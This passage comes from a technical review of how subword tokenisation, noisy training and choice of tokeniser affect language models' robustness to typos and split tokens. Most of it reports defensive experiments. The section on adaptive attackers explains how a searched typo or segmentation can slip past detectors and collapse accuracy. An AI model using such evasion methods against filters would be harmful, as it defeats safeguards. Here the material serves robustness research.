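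The amount of splitting BPE-dropout produces is hard to control. Steger and colleagues applied it to one sentence 50,000 times using Llama 3's tokeniser. Skipping merges with a probability of 0.1 added 0.75 splits on average. A probability of 0.5 added 22 on average, but individual runs ranged from 6 to 44. Some segmentations also came up far more often than others.

They compared it with methods that set the number of splits directly. StochasTok repeatedly cuts a random token into two others from the vocabulary. It can't turn "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because that would require "revol" or "volution" as an intermediate token, and the vocabulary has neither. Steger and colleagues therefore designed Uniform-K, which samples evenly from all segmentations with a chosen number of splits.

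They fine-tuned Llama-1b on questions about the letters in words, using each method. These are the results on normally tokenised questions and the change when they split the questions at random:

| Fine-tuning | Normal tokens | Change with random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok, light | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok, heavy | 95.0% | −0.3 points |
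| Uniform-K, light | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| Uniform-K, heavy | 94.8% | +2.8 points |

Gaining robustness to random splits barely lowered clean accuracy here. BPE-dropout also improved robustness, though the more even methods matched or beat it at similar levels of splitting.

The loss in accuracy was larger when Steger and colleagues used StochasTok from the start of training. They trained a very small model, with 50 million parameters, once on normal tokens and once with one extra split for every two tokens. On normally tokenised questions, the version trained with extra splits scored 33.0% rather than 37.8% on ARC-E, a set of school science questions, and 61% rather than 66% on COPA, which asks about causes and effects. This was partly because the model also learned to write unusual segmentations, which left less probability for the normal ones. Fine-tuning can avoid this by varying only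 the tokens of the question, not those of the answer.

All of these tests change the tokens but not the letters, so they don't measure how well the training protects against typos. Some evidence on typos comes from the same small model, whose accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on questions with keyboard errors but fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on questions with altered contractions. Judging by the percentages, each set has about 41 questions, so the gain is five questions and the loss is seven.

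### Training on misspelt text

Training on text that contains typos addresses the problem more directly. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to classify news by topic (AG News) and film reviews by sentiment (SST-2). In one version, they replaced random characters in some of the training texts but kept the right answers. Each cell gives the accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, then after fine-tuning with noise:

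| Model and task | Clean | 10% of characters altered | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AG News | 67%, 68% | 67%, 69% | 62%, 67% | 46%, 59% |
| 1.5B, SST-2 | 90%, 87% | 79%, 77% | 71%, 68% | 57%, 62% |
| 7B, AG News | 76%, 72% | 76%, 73% | 76%, 71% | 61%, 66% |
| 7B, SST-2 | 91%, 91% | 83%, 88% | 71%, 77% | 55%, 74% |

Tao and colleagues say that training on noise preserves accuracy on clean text, but it lowered that accuracy by 3 or 4 points in two of the four cases. In those two cases, the trained model also did worse when 10% or 20% of characters were altered. The gains were consistent only at 30%, when most words contain an error. That is much more damage than a careless typist or an attacker making a few edits would cause.

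In another experiment, they continued training a range of language models on noisy text, then measured how much random characters shifted their next-token probabilities. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average shift fell from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with missing words produced the same improvement. The two averages cover different numbers of models, but the result suggests that much of the gain comes from general practice with damaged text rather than from learning to read broken tokens.

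Adding robustness to a finished model was harder. When Tao and colleagues trained only the last four layers on noisy text, the model's accuracy on its normal tasks fell to nearly zero. At a tenth of the learning rate, the model kept its clean accuracy but gained only 5 to 8 points on SST-2 under noise.

### Fine-tuning code models

For code, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming requests. They added typos, swaps, random capitals, synonyms and rewritten sentences to the requests in some versions of the training set. They ran one model at two levels of numerical precision, so the averages cover six sets of results on HumanEval:

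| Training | Clean prompts | Edited prompts | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning on edited requests | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Nearly all the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the score on edited prompts by 20 points. Training on edited prompts added another half point to that score but lowered the score on clean prompts by one point. The relative loss overstates the benefit of this extra training because it shrinks when the clean score falls.

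The untrained models' score of 6.2% is also suspiciously low. In the same group's robustness tests, described earlier, a related CodeGen model lost only 10% of its score to ordinary typos, while the untrained CodeGen model here lost 67%. The edits here were more varied, but part of the difference may come from how the untrained models handled the prompt format, a problem that any fine-tuning could fix.

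Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training StarCoder-1B on character edits raised its score on prompts with such edits from 14.3% to 15.6%, but lowered its score on clean prompts from 21.3% to 17.9%. Training on a mixture of all the edits did better than training on character edits alone, scoring 16.6% on prompts with character edits and 20.2% on clean prompts. Liu and colleagues found that altering 50% to 70% of the training requests gave the best balance between robustness and accuracy on clean prompts.

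### Random noise and attackers who adapt

Although Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who searches for harmful prompts, they tested their models on edits made without such a search. The noise tests by Zhu, Zhuo and Tao and their colleagues also used edits made without a search. These results show how well a defence handles accidental edits or fixed patterns of noise, but an attacker can search for an edit that gets past it.

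Suppose a detector catches 80% of typos. If an attacker has 20 possible typos for a word and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes undetected is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

The attacker can often test this without sending any queries, because many tokenisers and small language models are public. They could also favour edits that leave no unusual pieces because they form another real word, such as "from" for "form". A detector still makes the attack harder, because the typo must both escape detection and change the answer, but none of these studies measured how much harder.

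Only Steger and colleagues tested their training against a search, which looked for the most harmful segmentation. The search lowered Llama-1b's accuracy from 94% to 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 69.6% after training with Uniform-K. Random splits did much less damage to both models, so random tests greatly understated what a determined attacker could do.

Prompting without training also gave some of this protection. When Steger and colleagues put five examples with varied segmentations in the prompt of the larger Llama-8b, its accuracy under attack rose from 18.8% to about 50%. In both results, however, the attacker controlled the tokens directly. No one has tested whether the same training would protect against a search for harmful typos.

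### Choosing a different tokeniser

Replacing the tokeniser means training a new model, but it could prevent some words from breaking. *TokSuite* provides the best comparison of tokenisers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, each with about one billion parameters, that differed only in their tokenisers. The models had the same design, the same mix of training data and, wherever their vocabularies overlapped, the same starting values. One used the tokeniser of ByT5, an earlier Google model that reads text as single bytes.

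The benchmark starts with simple questions that most of the models answer correctly, such as the capital of France. People then rewrote them with realistic errors in five languages. These are the relative losses for some of the tokenisers:

| Tokeniser | English spelling and grammar | English noise | Noise in other languages | Average, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
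| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Comma | 5% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 | 14% | 16% | 25% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

"Noise" includes typos, scanning errors, misplaced spaces and look-alike characters.

The byte model lost the least from English spelling and grammar errors, but its loss from English noise was close to average. Typos can't break up its tokens, so this remaining loss supports the earlier evidence that segmentation is only part of the problem.

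Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that compare sentences. When a tenth of the characters were altered, a model that reads single characters kept 70% of its score on clean text, while three subword models kept 49% to 55%. The character model still lost 30% even though none of its tokens broke. The models also differed in their original training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of fragmentation.

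TokenMonster had the smallest average loss of accuracy in *TokSuite*, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and was built only from English text. It looks ahead before choosing a split, and it uses the same token for "hello" with and without a space before it. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this consistency helps, but TokenMonster differs from the other tokenizers in several ways at once. Its model also did worse on unedited questions.

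XGLM's tokeniser converts decorative Unicode letters into ordinary ones before splitting the text. With this step, such characters reduce the model's performance by 11%, compared with an average of 53%. However, the model can't reproduce the original styling, and the conversion wouldn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one.

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more for robustness than model size. They trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters using Llama's tokeniser, and the average losses were 26%, 26% and 22%. The exception was noise, which larger models handled better, so the conclusion is weakest for typos.

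The main cost of reading bytes is length. Every model in *TokSuite* trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model and 471 for the one with Gemma-2's tokeniser. The byte model therefore needs about 4.7 times as many tokens for the same text. In a standard model, the feed-forward networks would do 4.7 times as much work. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so the number of comparisons would grow by a factor of

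4.7² ≈ 22

Newer designs reduce the computation needed by grouping bytes into longer units inside the model. *TokSuite* leaves them out because they change the model's structure as well as its tokeniser, so its results don't show whether these designs keep the byte model's resistance to spelling errors.
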